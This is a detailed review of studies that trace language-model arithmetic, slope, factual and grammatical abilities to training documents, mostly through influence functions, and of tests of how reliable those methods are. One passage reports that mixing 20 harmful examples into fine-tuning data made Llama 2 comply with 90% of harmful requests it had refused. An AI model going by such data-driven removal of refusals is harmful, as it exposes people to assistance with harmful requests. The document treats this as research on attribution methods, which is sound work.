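The content of the documents is a better guide. For each question, Ruis and colleagues searched the top 100 documents by keyword and read the matches. They then had Command R+, a Cohere model with about 100 billion parameters, search the top 500 for the answer, and checked what it found. The answer to a reasoning question counted as found only if the result of every step appeared, though not necessarily in the same document.

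Ruis and colleagues found the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. They specify in their post that these are shares of the questions the models answered correctly, so they amount to 11 and 6 questions out of 20. The figure for the 35B model is probably lower because its questions were more obscure. For reasoning, they found two complete answers with the 7B model and none with the 35B model. They report that those two make up 7.4% of the reasoning questions the 7B model got right, which implies that it got 27 of the 40 right.

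Among the factual questions that the models got wrong, the right answer turned up once for each model. This is to be expected, because the scores concern the answer the model wrote, and a page with the correct fact does not make a wrong answer more likely.

Some answers appeared in several documents. The answer to the question about the tallest mountain was in the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7, and the first was a trivia list that included almost the same question. The name of the artist who painted 32 canvases of Campbell's soup cans appeared in five of the top 500 documents. Sometimes the answer was in a document in another language, such as a Portuguese news item about a climber on Everest.

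One of the two reasoning answers was for (5 − 3) × 12. The document ranked second was a page of exercises on the order of operations, which contained 5 − 3 = 2 as part of a longer calculation. The document ranked 68th contained 2 × 12 = 24. But the page of exercises was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it must have been influential mainly for some reason other than containing 5 − 3 = 2. The trivia list was in the top ten for only 4 of the 40 factual questions and contained the answers to two of them. A page stating that housefly larvae are called maggots was in the top ten only for the question about those larvae.

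Requiring every step makes the test harder to pass for reasoning than for facts. If stored steps appeared as often as stored facts did with the 7B model, both steps of an arithmetic problem would appear together about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55), and all three steps of a slope problem about 17% of the time. At the 35B model's rate of 30%, both steps of an equation would appear together 9% of the time, and all three steps of a slope problem only 3%. Finding no complete answers with the 35B model is therefore not very surprising. But single steps were also scarce. In the top 1,000 documents for each question, Ruis and colleagues found nine documents with the result of a step for the 7B model, and four for the 35B model.

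To check that the answers were in the sample, the researchers searched a random part of it for keywords. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the result of at least one step in a document outside the top 500. For example, the sum 5 + 4 = 9 appeared in a document ranked 2,140th for a question that needs it. They also found one more complete answer, split between two documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st. The second is near the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that most reduced the likelihood of the model's answer.

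This is good evidence that the 7B model did not rely on stored sums for its arithmetic. The evidence is much weaker for slopes and linear equations, because the same search found the results of only three steps outside the top documents across both tasks. Ruis and colleagues expect the keyword search missed many more, so it is hard to know whether stored results had little influence on the slope answers or were mostly missing from the sample.

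### Formulas and code

For the slope questions, the documents that ranked highly often showed how to calculate the slope between two points. Ruis and colleagues found such documents in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the 7B model, and for all 20 with the 35B model. They found 20 of these documents in all, 7 with code and 13 with equations. One has a JavaScript function that takes two points, handles vertical lines first, and then divides the difference in y by the difference in x. Another has a multiple-choice question about the slope of the line through P(x₁, y₁) and Q(x₂, y₂), and the correct option is the formula.

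These pages fit the procedural hypothesis very well, but they make up only a small part of the rankings. The top 100 documents for each of 20 questions give 2,000 places in total, and the slope pages occupied 38 of them for the 7B model and 51 for the 35B model.

To characterise the rest, the researchers asked Command R+ to label the top 500 documents for each question from a list of descriptions. For arithmetic, the most common specific label was similar arithmetic on other numbers, such as much larger ones, which applied to almost half of the documents. For slopes, it was similar arithmetic on similar numbers. These labels deserve some caution, as Command R+ applied one of them, "reasoning traces", to almost every document, and Ruis and colleagues had to drop it from the list. For the 7B model's slope questions, Command R+ also used the label for mathematics that calculates the slope between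 two points about 2,500 times out of a possible 10,000, a far larger share than the search by hand had found. Either the hand search missed many such pages or Command R+ applied the label too loosely.

For linear equations, Command R+ most often assigned the label for mathematics that contains linear equations without solving them. It used this label more than five times as often as the one for mathematics that solves an equation for a variable. However, it also very often assigned the label for similar algebraic operations on similar numbers, which would fit a learned procedure.

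Ruis and colleagues also compared the sources of the influential documents with the training data. Among the top 50 documents for reasoning questions, those from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with a large programming section, were 50 times as common as in the training data with the 7B model and 62 times as common with the 35B model. Other sources of code were about twice as common as in the training data among the top 5,000 to 50,000 documents. For factual questions, code was about half as common as in the training data in that range, and Wikipedia was five or six times as common in the top 50.

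They take this as evidence that code is important for mathematical reasoning. However, StackExchange and code are about as overrepresented at the bottom of the ranking, among the documents that make the reasoning traces less likely, as they are at the top. Both are also overrepresented for the control questions, which require no reasoning. Papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, are less overrepresented for those controls, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that arXiv may be the source with a real connection to reasoning.

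Lee and colleagues show why a large presence at both ends of a ranking is difficult to interpret. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, half on web text and half on synthetic arithmetic in four forms:

- worked examples in the same format as the test
- single sums, such as 88 × 2 = 176
- calculations explained in words
- the same calculations written as short pieces of code

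The training data contained problems that multiply and then add, and the test problems reversed the order.

Worked examples and single sums were between 2.1 and 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and equally overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. This showed that the model was sensitive to these kinds of text, but their average score was close to zero. To find out which kinds of text the model needed, Lee and colleagues removed each in turn from a stage of the larger model's training. With a random selection removed, the model solved 148 of 200 test problems. It solved none without the worked examples and 126 without the single sums. It solved 139 without the code and about 144 without the explanations in words, which they regard as close to the random result.

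The code in that experiment only repeated calculations that the model could also learn from the other formats, and the worked examples had the advantage of matching the test, so the result does not mean that code was useless to the Cohere models. But counting code among the influential documents can't establish that it helped overall. Later training experiments address that question by changing how much code a model sees.

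### A correct slope with a false explanation

An influence score measures what made the model's text more likely, including any mistakes in it. For example, when finding the slope through (93, 28) and (74, 47), the 7B model multiplied 1/−1 by −1 "to reverse the direction of the line" and wrote −1/1. Multiplying both the top and the bottom by −1 would legitimately give the same fraction and leave the slope unchanged. The model may have simplified the fraction correctly but described the step wrongly, or it may have changed the sign for the stated reason and then failed to carry the change through to the answer.

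The models also left some sign errors uncorrected. On a slope question in the post by Ruis and colleagues, both models took sensible steps but got the wrong sign. They seem to know the procedure but execute it unreliably. Recalling stored subtractions could produce the same error, though. People write 93 − 74 = 19 more often than 74 − 93 = −19, so a model that recalls the more familiar version will lose the minus sign.

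For any of these answers, a document that encourages a needless or mistaken step counts as helpful, just as a page with the formula does. The share of correct answers therefore matters when interpreting the rankings. If the 7B model got only 27 of its 40 reasoning questions right, about a third of its reasoning rankings show which documents contributed to a wrong answer.

### Documents missing from the sample

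Ruis and colleagues raise the most serious objection to their own study. They scored only a sample of the training data, and the documents that matter most for reasoning might be among those they left out. The models may retrieve the steps from pages so rare that a random sample contains hardly any of them. The rankings would then consist of weakly influential documents, with few answers near the top, much like the rankings in the study.

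This objection is less plausible the more common the steps are. Suppose the sample contains one training document in 500. It will almost certainly miss a page that occurs once, but if 5,000 pages contain a particular sum, about ten of them should be in the sample. Simple sums such as 5 − 3 = 2 must occur on many pages, and Ruis and colleagues argue that models are unlikely to depend on rare documents for subtraction and multiplication with small numbers. Their argument is convincing for the arithmetic questions, but a result such as 74 − 93 = −19 is much less common, so the objection is stronger for the slope questions.

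They also give three specific replies. The first is that the influential documents they found are clearly relevant to the questions, while answers to many of the steps were in the sample but had little influence. For arithmetic, the low influence of these answers addresses the objection directly, but they judged the relevance of the influential documents by eye. Sindlinger and colleagues object that the study did not verify that high-scoring documents have the property that matters, because a document may rank highly for some other feature it shares with the query. In their own tests on smaller models, at most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences for a factual query mentioned both parts of the fact, such as a country and its capital. If the method often fails to rank the source of a fact near the top, the absence of an arithmetic result from the top is also weaker evidence that the result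 had little influence.

The second reply is that scores for questions on the same task are correlated. We would have little reason to expect this if the models only looked up separate results, so it suggests that they learned something general from the sampled documents. But the correlation doesn't measure how much influence those documents had. The formula pages could slightly affect all 20 slope questions even if pages missing from the sample supplied most of each answer.

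The third reply is that the control questions mostly lack these correlations. This makes it less likely that the correlations come from the subject or style of the questions, but it doesn't show what the missing documents contained. The steeper power law for the 35B model's reasoning questions makes the problem slightly worse, because when influence is more concentrated, a sample that misses a few documents can leave out more of it.

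Retrieval from rare documents is thus a poor explanation of the arithmetic results. For slopes, the pages with formulas make pure retrieval unlikely, but the model could still be applying a learned formula while recalling some of the differences from memory. Ruis and colleagues present their findings as evidence rather than proof.

### Stages, layers and tasks outside the study

The study covers only pretraining data, although the models that produced the answers had also been fine-tuned. Ruis and colleagues justify this by citing earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly enhanced abilities that a model already had. But step-by-step solutions in the fine-tuning data could have shaped the layout of the answers, and the layout affected the correlations.

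The choice of tasks also makes the study more likely to find procedural reasoning. All three tasks are simple school mathematics with small whole numbers, and the models had to be good at them already. A model is more likely to have learned a general method for a task it gets right 80% of the time than for one it usually fails. Other kinds of reasoning, such as inferring a rule from examples, may work differently.

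Ruis and colleagues suggest that pretraining data need not cover every case of a task, and could instead focus on demonstrating procedures for many kinds of problem. Their results support the first suggestion within a task, most clearly for slope problems. They found no sign that documents about one task helped with another, so on this evidence a developer would still need demonstrations of each kind of problem.

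Finally, the scores leave out the attention layers. The specific numbers in a slope question had little effect on the correlations, and Ruis and colleagues suggest that the attention layers may determine the part of the answer that depends on those numbers. If so, a document that improved how the model handles numbers could have a large effect that the scores miss. The method would then be better suited to detecting a memorized subtraction, which would be stored in the feed-forward layers like other facts, than to finding the documents that taught a model to subtract.

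## Other studies that trace abilities to training text

Nobody appears to have repeated the Cohere study on a model with public training data, such as Olmo 3. Doing so would be valuable because anyone could search the complete training text for a result such as 74 − 93 = −19, then compute the influence of every page that contains it. For now, the best check on the contrast Ruis and colleagues found between facts and reasoning comes from studies that used other methods and mostly other tasks.

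### Counting phrases in the training text

Researchers can also look for retrieval, with much less computation, by counting how often the training text pairs a question with its answer. If a model answers from stored text, it should be most confident where those pairings are most frequent. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, tested this on Pythia, a family of models with 13 million to 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 207 billion tokens. They also reported some results for two early OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens of public text.

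The researchers paired phrases from each question with phrases from its correct answer and kept the pairs that a separate model rated as close in meaning. For each pair, they counted the documents containing both phrases and divided by the number of times the question phrase occurs. If the question phrase occurs 1,000 times and 200 documents contain both, the estimated probability of the answer phrase is 0.2. They then calculated the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities the language model gives the same answer phrases. A high correlation means that the model tends to give higher probabilities to answer phrases with higher estimates, a pattern the researchers call distributional memorization.

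On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation was above 0.35 for three-word phrases and rose with model size. On GSM8K, the school-level word problems, the correlation was not significant for either family of models. Results on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects, were in between. With three-word phrases, the correlation was stronger for subjects that mainly require knowledge than for those that require reasoning, but with five-word phrases it was similar for both groups.

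The difference between trivia and word problems makes sense. The answer to a trivia question is usually a name, and many pages that mention both the name and the question's subject will state the fact. In the GSM8K problem about the ducks, the answer depends on 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 and 9 × 2 = 18. Plenty of pages mention both eggs and selling, but the number of such pages doesn't determine which calculation comes next. So a model that works the problem out should show little correlation with the counts.

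A model that can't solve the problem should do the same, and these models mostly couldn't. The Pythia models got less than 5% of GSM8K right without further tuning, and the larger OLMo model got about 3%. The comparison uses the probabilities of phrases from correct solutions, which the models could rarely have produced. Wang and colleagues also define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so any departure from the counts qualifies as generalisation, even one caused by errors. When they compared the two rankings on GSM8K, the share of pairs in opposite orders grew with model size, and they concluded that generalisation drives the improvement. But two unrelated rankings disagree on about half of all pairs, so growing disagreement may only mean that the counts matter less. The trivia result is good evidence that factual answers follow the training text, but the GSM8K result is weak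 evidence about how a model reasons when it succeeds.

Counting text also differs from estimating its causal influence, because a count shows only what the training data contains. In the larger models that Wang and colleagues tested, performance on all four tasks, including translation, tended to rise with the number of matching phrase pairs in the Pile. They accept that memorization could explain this, but so could better generalization from more relevant text.

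To get closer to a causal measure, the researchers estimated the influence of 50 documents per test question by adding up gradient products over saved copies of Pythia from throughout training. Documents with both phrases had more influence than documents with only the answer phrase. In the largest model, influence was highest for trivia, which agrees with the Cohere study's finding that individual documents matter more for facts. The researchers left GSM8K out of this check, so it provides no estimate for multi-step problems.

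In a last experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions in wording that was either more or less common in the training text. Common wording was better for trivia, where the larger OLMo model scored 36.4%, compared with 29.8% for uncommon wording. Uncommon wording was slightly better for GSM8K, at 3.1% compared with 2.5%, but with scores this low and one prompt of each kind, that difference could easily be noise.

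Exact matching has a similar weakness, because a match shows only that a model had the opportunity to memorize the text. OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, the research institute that develops Olmo, finds passages of a model's output that occur word for word in its training data. In one example, a model calculated a binomial coefficient while answering a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The whole expression appeared several times in the training data, and Ai2 comments that the model could easily have memorized it.

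### Facts that the influential passages do not state

In the Cohere study, the influential documents did not contain the answers to many factual questions, perhaps because the answers were not in the sample of training text. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by searching all the training text of their 8-billion-parameter model for passages that influenced its predictions of 5,415 facts. Even so, the ten passages ranked highest by their method, TrackStar, often did not state the fact, even when a keyword search could find a passage that did.

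Many of the influential passages instead shared a name with the question or the answer. For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. Asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about another Alemayehu, a political science professor in California. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may be guessing in such cases from associations between names and nationalities. For a question about another person's native language, the top passage gave the person's birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess.

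Chang and colleagues found that the training text contained the statement of a fact, but other passages had more influence on the model's answer. A correct factual answer is therefore not always retrieved, which makes facts a less reliable standard for judging reasoning. The finding also weakens the Cohere study's argument, which took the low ranking of stored sums as evidence that the model had not relied on them.

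They also found that the share of top passages stating the fact fell for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 occurrences. Some of these were faulty test items, such as one asking which country "City" is in. Another possible reason is that the model learns very common facts early, so a page stating one hardly changes the model by the end of training, when researchers compute the gradients. Similarly, a model might have stored 5 − 3 = 2 from thousands of pages, and each page could still get a low score.

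The comparison between facts and reasoning within the Cohere study is more reliable, because the researchers used the same method for both and found answers to factual questions far more often. Early learning could still lower the scores for simple sums more than for facts such as the height of Everest.

With larger models and longer training, passages that state the fact ranked higher in influence, which is closer to what a human reader would expect. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that counts and confidence were more strongly linked in larger models answering trivia. Both results suggest that a model depends more on explicit statements of facts as it improves, though neither concerns multi-step problems.

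### Whole regions of text

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, consider scores for single documents too unreliable to support claims on their own, so they combine scores over whole regions of the training text. Their study is the closest to a replication of the Cohere work. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and combined its base and fine-tuned versions in the same way as Ruis and colleagues, but they computed the scores with TrackStar, included the attention layers, and chose different tasks.

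A classifier sorted the web pages and PDFs in Olmo 3's training data by topic and format. There were 24 of each, giving 576 combinations, or bins, such as forum questions about social life. Matlin and colleagues drew up to 10,000 documents from each bin, or 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion distinct documents, and averaged the influence scores within each bin.

Averaging helps because random errors tend to cancel. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the error in their average is a hundredth of the typical error in one score. Lee and colleagues likewise found that rankings of kinds of text were more stable than rankings of individual blocks. Averaging can't remove an error that all the documents in a bin share, such as one caused by their layout.

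Matlin and colleagues averaged the gradients of all the questions in each test into a single query, so they could not check whether a document that helped with one question also helped with others. In the Cohere study, that overlap was the best sign of a shared procedure.

They compared four multiple-choice tests meant to measure either reasoning or knowledge, in either social matters or science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The reasoning tests were SocialIQA, which covers everyday situations and people's motives, and ARC-Challenge, which contains school science questions. The knowledge tests were the social science and STEM parts of MMLU. Each test's profile is its average influence score in each of the 576 bins. The last column of the table gives the results of a check in which the model "unlearned" selected documents.

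| Test | Intended to measure | Correlation with SocialIQA's profile | Extra accuracy lost after unlearning influential documents (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | – | 1.60 |
| ARC-Challenge | STEM reasoning | 0.22 | −0.26 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social knowledge | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| MMLU STEM | STEM knowledge | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The profiles for ARC-Challenge and the two MMLU tests correlated with one another at between 0.76 and 0.86, and technical documentation was the most helpful format for all three. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning in general draws on different text from knowledge. Only SocialIQA differed. Its most helpful format was customer support, followed by documentation and FAQ lists, and literature was a helpful topic for it but a harmful one for the other three. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026)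 likewise describes social-science knowledge as much closer to STEM knowledge and reasoning than to social reasoning.

The study therefore did not reproduce a general split between reasoning and recall. The reasoning and recall labels may partly explain this, since a model can answer some school science questions by recalling a fact, and many MMLU questions require mathematics or logic. The queries also paired each question with its correct answer and contained no worked steps, so the scores do not show which text helps a model produce a reasoning trace.

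Matlin and colleagues found that the social and STEM tests differed more in which topics influenced them when the tests measured reasoning than when they measured knowledge. The largest gap for any topic was 0.91 standard deviations between the reasoning tests and 0.63 between the knowledge tests. They infer that reasoning depends more on text from its own domain than knowledge does. This would agree with the Cohere study, where documents that helped with slopes did not tend to help with linear equations. However, the two knowledge tests are parts of the same exam-style benchmark, while the reasoning tests come from separate projects and differ in style, which could widen the gap.

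The highest-scoring bin for SocialIQA, with an average 16 standard deviations above the mean for all bins, combined literature with customer support and consisted largely of short questions and answers for book clubs. It held only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents in the 576 bins. Because every bin was sampled equally, the scores show how much a typical document of each kind helps, regardless of how many such documents the model saw. The book-club pages may therefore be unusually helpful individually but account for very little of the model's social reasoning.

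Ai2 suggests that such conversational writing may support reasoning more broadly, because it was more influential for both reasoning tests than for the knowledge tests. For ARC-Challenge, though, the book-club bin had negative influence on both the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. It did less harm there than on the knowledge tests, but it did not help.

Matlin and colleagues checked whether the influential documents mattered by using unlearning, a short round of extra training meant to undo what a model learned from chosen documents. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), the data page for the study, they compared the 200 most influential documents in each topic with 1,000 random ones from the same topic. Across 24 topics and three runs of each, unlearning the 200 influential documents lowered the model's SocialIQA score by a median of 1.6 points more than unlearning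 the 1,000 random ones. The differences for the knowledge tests were close to zero. On ARC-Challenge, the STEM reasoning test, unlearning the random documents lowered the score slightly more, so the influence scores for that test failed the check.

The researchers repeated the work on Comma and DCLM, two other 7-billion-parameter models with open training data. Unlearning again did selective damage, but the influential regions were different, so the regions that support an ability apparently depend on the training data. The experiments do not test what Ruis and colleagues reported about code, because the bins cover only web pages and PDFs and exclude the separate collections of code and mathematics in Olmo 3's training data.

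### Learning from other tasks and other sentences

In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) looked for transfer between mathematics and programming. They traced abilities to fine-tuning data, so their results concern what fine-tuning adds to a model that already learned much about both subjects in pretraining. As in the Cohere study, they used EK-FAC and analyzed only the feed-forward layers. For each subject, they measured each training example's influence on the average log-probability of 100 correct answers.

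Kou and colleagues first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 100,000 mathematics examples and 75,000 coding examples. The most influential examples for GSM8K were mostly mathematical, though many coding examples also scored highly. For a test of short Python programs, the most influential examples were mostly code, but many mathematics examples scored highly too. Among the mathematics examples, those that introduced an unknown x helped most with code, and difficult problems helped more than easy ones. But the study considered only examples with positive scores. Since code was common at both ends of the Cohere rankings, high positive scores for some coding examples do not establish that code helped with mathematics on balance.

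They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 mathematics and coding problems with long reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. Harder mathematics and coding problems had more influence on the model's mathematics, but easier coding problems had more influence on its code. To test this, they replaced easy mathematics problems with hard ones and hard coding problems with easy ones, and trained the model again. They also tried the reverse. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three mathematics tests and on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

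| Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| Harder mathematics, easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| Easier mathematics, harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |

The doubled score on AIME 2024 is a gain of only three problems, from three to six out of 30. The opposite exchange also beat the original mix on both AIME tests. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the two exchanges tied on AIME 2025, and the recommended one improved the coding score by only 0.2 points. Kou and colleagues also changed the mathematics and the code together, so the better mathematics scores may come from harder mathematics problems. The retraining gives some support to their choice of data, but it does not isolate transfer between the subjects.

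They also measured the influence of each sentence within an example by deleting it and recalculating the score for the rest. Passages that contain a search for another approach after the right answer had a positive influence on both subjects. When they cut all such passages from the training data and fine-tuned again, the model's score fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500 and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench. Looking for a second approach is useful on many kinds of problem, so this is a plausible example of a general habit learned from worked solutions, though the cut also left the model with less text to learn from.

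The researchers also looked at single tokens, highlighting the top 5% by influence in the 100 most influential examples for each subject. In mathematics these were mainly connecting words, such as "Wait", "However" and "Therefore", while in code they were mainly headings and syntax. Openings such as "Okay, so I" also stood out. This adds to the suspicion that influence scores for a whole reasoning trace partly reflect how the model organises its explanation.

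Grammar offers a cleaner test of whether a model can learn a rule from text that does not contain the case being tested. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences that differ in one respect. For example, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is grammatical, but the version ending in "herself" is not. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

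The researchers trained five models with 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, changing only the random starting point. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences by influence and used hand-written rules to discard those that contained the phenomenon itself. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, which they called indirect evidence, from the training data and retrained each model from its original starting point.

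Removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. This held for every phenomenon in all five models, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence reduced accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing the evidence for a different phenomenon. Removing sentences chosen because they shared words with the test also reduced accuracy less. The indirect evidence was distinguished by its structure, meeting parts of the phenomenon's structural definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

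This result closely resembles what the procedural hypothesis predicts for slopes, where a page can help because it uses the same method on other numbers. Dai and colleagues confirmed the effect by retraining, which Ruis and colleagues did not do for their mathematics questions. The resemblance is sometimes closer than the term "indirect" suggests. For plurals, passives and the agreement of nouns with words such as "this" and "these", the rules discarded a construction only if it used words from the test, so the indirect evidence could include the same construction with other words, like a slope exercise with different points. But choosing between two sentences takes a single judgement, so the experiment does not show whether a model can learn from such text to carry out several steps in the right order.

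## Tests of whether influence scores find the data that matter

Dai and colleagues could check their influence scores by removing sentences and retraining, because each of their grammar models had only 67 million parameters. This was impractical for Ruis and colleagues with the pretraining data of the Cohere models, so their findings about slopes and arithmetic depend on estimates that nobody has compared with the actual effects of removing data. Other researchers have made this comparison on smaller networks and on fine-tuned language models, with results ranging from near-perfect agreement to none.

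### Why the estimate can differ from retraining

Early doubts about influence scores came from tests on very small networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) trained networks on Iris, a set of flower measurements, and computed the Hessian exactly. They compared each training example's influence score with the change they measured after removing that example and training the network further. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it was also lower in deeper networks.

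Because the Hessian was exact, most of the problem must come from the assumptions that the loss is convex and that training has reached its minimum.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured what causes the gap between influence estimates and the results of retraining. Three differences accounted for most of it. First, retraining from scratch begins at random parameters and may reach a different minimum of the loss, whereas the influence function describes the region around the model's existing parameters. Second, the damping constant keeps the estimate close to those parameters. Third, if the original training stopped early, much of what changes on retraining is the effect of more training. The linear approximation and the approximate inversion of the Hessian contributed much less.

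Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give a good estimate of a quantity they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which differs from the result of retraining. They compute it by adjusting the trained model so that one example counts for less, while penalising changes to the model's other predictions and to its parameters. The table gives the rank correlation between influence scores and three kinds of real adjustment, for five image networks and 20 deleted examples each.

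| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the existing parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feed-forward network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The correlations are noisy because they come from only twenty deletions, but those in the first column are close to zero for every network. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* explains that the estimate resembles fine-tuning near the final parameters more than retraining from scratch. Grosse and colleagues later tested EK-FAC against this small adjustment, called the PBRF.

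Retraining is also a noisy standard. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Basu and colleagues found that even the real effect of leaving out one image was unreliable. Two training runs on identical data differ because of the random starting point and the order of the examples, and that difference can easily be larger than the effect of removing one document among billions.

The effects of removing single examples also don't add up to the effect of removing them as a group. In the earlier example, the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 6 is 3. Removing the 3 leaves the mean unchanged and removing the 6 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 1.5. Redundancy is probably a bigger problem for language models. If a thousand pages teach the slope formula and any hundred would be enough, deleting any one page has no effect. These effects add up to zero, but a model trained on none of the pages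 might be unable to find a slope. Bae and colleagues found that the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply as they removed more examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) describes how to correct group estimates by adding higher-order terms, but Ruis and colleagues scored documents one at a time.

For the Cohere models, a high influence score means that the finished model's answer is sensitive to a document, but not that the model needed the document to learn the method.

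### Poor results on fine-tuned language models

Even if influence scores match the PBRF, they are of little use if they fail to pick out examples that plainly changed a model's behaviour. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters on data whose effect they knew. In one experiment, they mixed 20 harmful examples with about 230 harmless ones. Llama 2 refused almost every harmful request after fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone. After fine-tuning on the mixture, it complied with 90% of harmful requests, so the 20 harmful examples must have been responsible.

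Influence methods that use the Hessian ranked a harmful example as the most influential in 0.3% and 7.3% of cases, and a plain product of gradients did so in 0.1%. Choosing at random would have done so in 8%. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal activations for two texts, ranked a harmful example first in 97.7% of cases. With Mistral, the influence methods did so in 10% to 21%.

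Arithmetic was the exception. On MathQA, a set of simple problems with worked steps in ten categories, the influence methods chose a training problem from the same category at least 94% of the time for both models. This is mildly reassuring for a study that applies influence scores to slope and arithmetic problems. But the product of gradients did as well as the methods that use a Hessian, and Li and colleagues attribute the success to matching gradients, not to a good estimate of curvature. Problems in the same category may also share wording, in which case a method that matched only the wording would score as highly.

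They give three reasons for the poor results, of which the one about damping is the least convincing. They argue that when the Hessian has few directions with any curvature, adding a damping constant λ makes its inverse nearly 1/λ in every direction, so the correction does nothing. That is true of the flat directions. With λ = 0.1, a flat direction is scaled by 10, but a direction with curvature 100 is scaled by 1/100.1, or about 0.01, and the gradients may lie along those steep directions.

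They also found that the influence methods' accuracy was unstable during fine-tuning, which makes it hard to choose when to compute the scores. Their last reason is that changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data changed its behaviour. However, an influence score also depends on the direction of the movement, and equal movements in different directions can have very different effects.

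Their experiments differ from the Cohere study in important ways. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and did not test EK-FAC. For most tasks, they also assumed that the most influential examples should be in the same category as the query, which favours any method based on similarity. The results for the harmful examples are harder to dismiss, because the cause is known from the fine-tuning results.

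### Removing influential examples and fine-tuning again

To test EK-FAC themselves, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a model and scored each fine-tuning example for its influence on 50 test questions. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest, five times for each setting. For comparison, they removed the same number of examples at random or by gradient similarity, the simple form of TracIn.

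The first test used GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, and 4,656 passages from Wikipedia. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Removing 300 passages at random gave a perplexity of 22.15. Removing the 300 passages ranked highest by TracIn instead gave 22.45, and removing the 300 ranked highest by influence functions gave 23.05, three times as large an increase over random removal.

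Influence functions estimate changes in probability, but accuracy matters more in a study of reasoning, so the next checks measured it in a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. In DROP, answering questions about a passage may require counting, adding or subtracting. RACE contains multiple-choice questions about a text. The table gives the share of the 50 questions that the model answered correctly.

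| Test | Examples removed | Random | TracIn | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 500 of 8,000 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DROP | 1,000 of 8,000 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| DROP | 1,500 of 8,000 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| DROP | 2,000 of 8,000 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| RACE | 1,000 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| RACE | 1,500 of 10,000 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| RACE | 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
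| RACE | 2,500 of 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

Removing the 2,000 most influential DROP examples made the model miss nine or ten more questions out of 50 than removing 2,000 at random, which is a real effect on accuracy. The advantage over TracIn is much less certain. At 2,000 examples it is two or three questions, no more than the spread between repeated runs, although Ruis and colleagues call most of these differences significant. They suggest that the Hessian matters less here because the model passed over the data only once, and that it matters more over longer training. If they are right, computing it would help more in pretraining.

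But all of these checks concern fine-tuning. The model trained on a few thousand examples from a known starting point, and the scores were computed at the end of that short run. A pretraining document is one of billions and may have influenced the model hundreds of thousands of steps before training ended. The checks also do not test the main study's combination of a fine-tuned model with its base version. Ruis and colleagues say that retraining on even a subset of the pretraining data would be worthwhile but extremely expensive.

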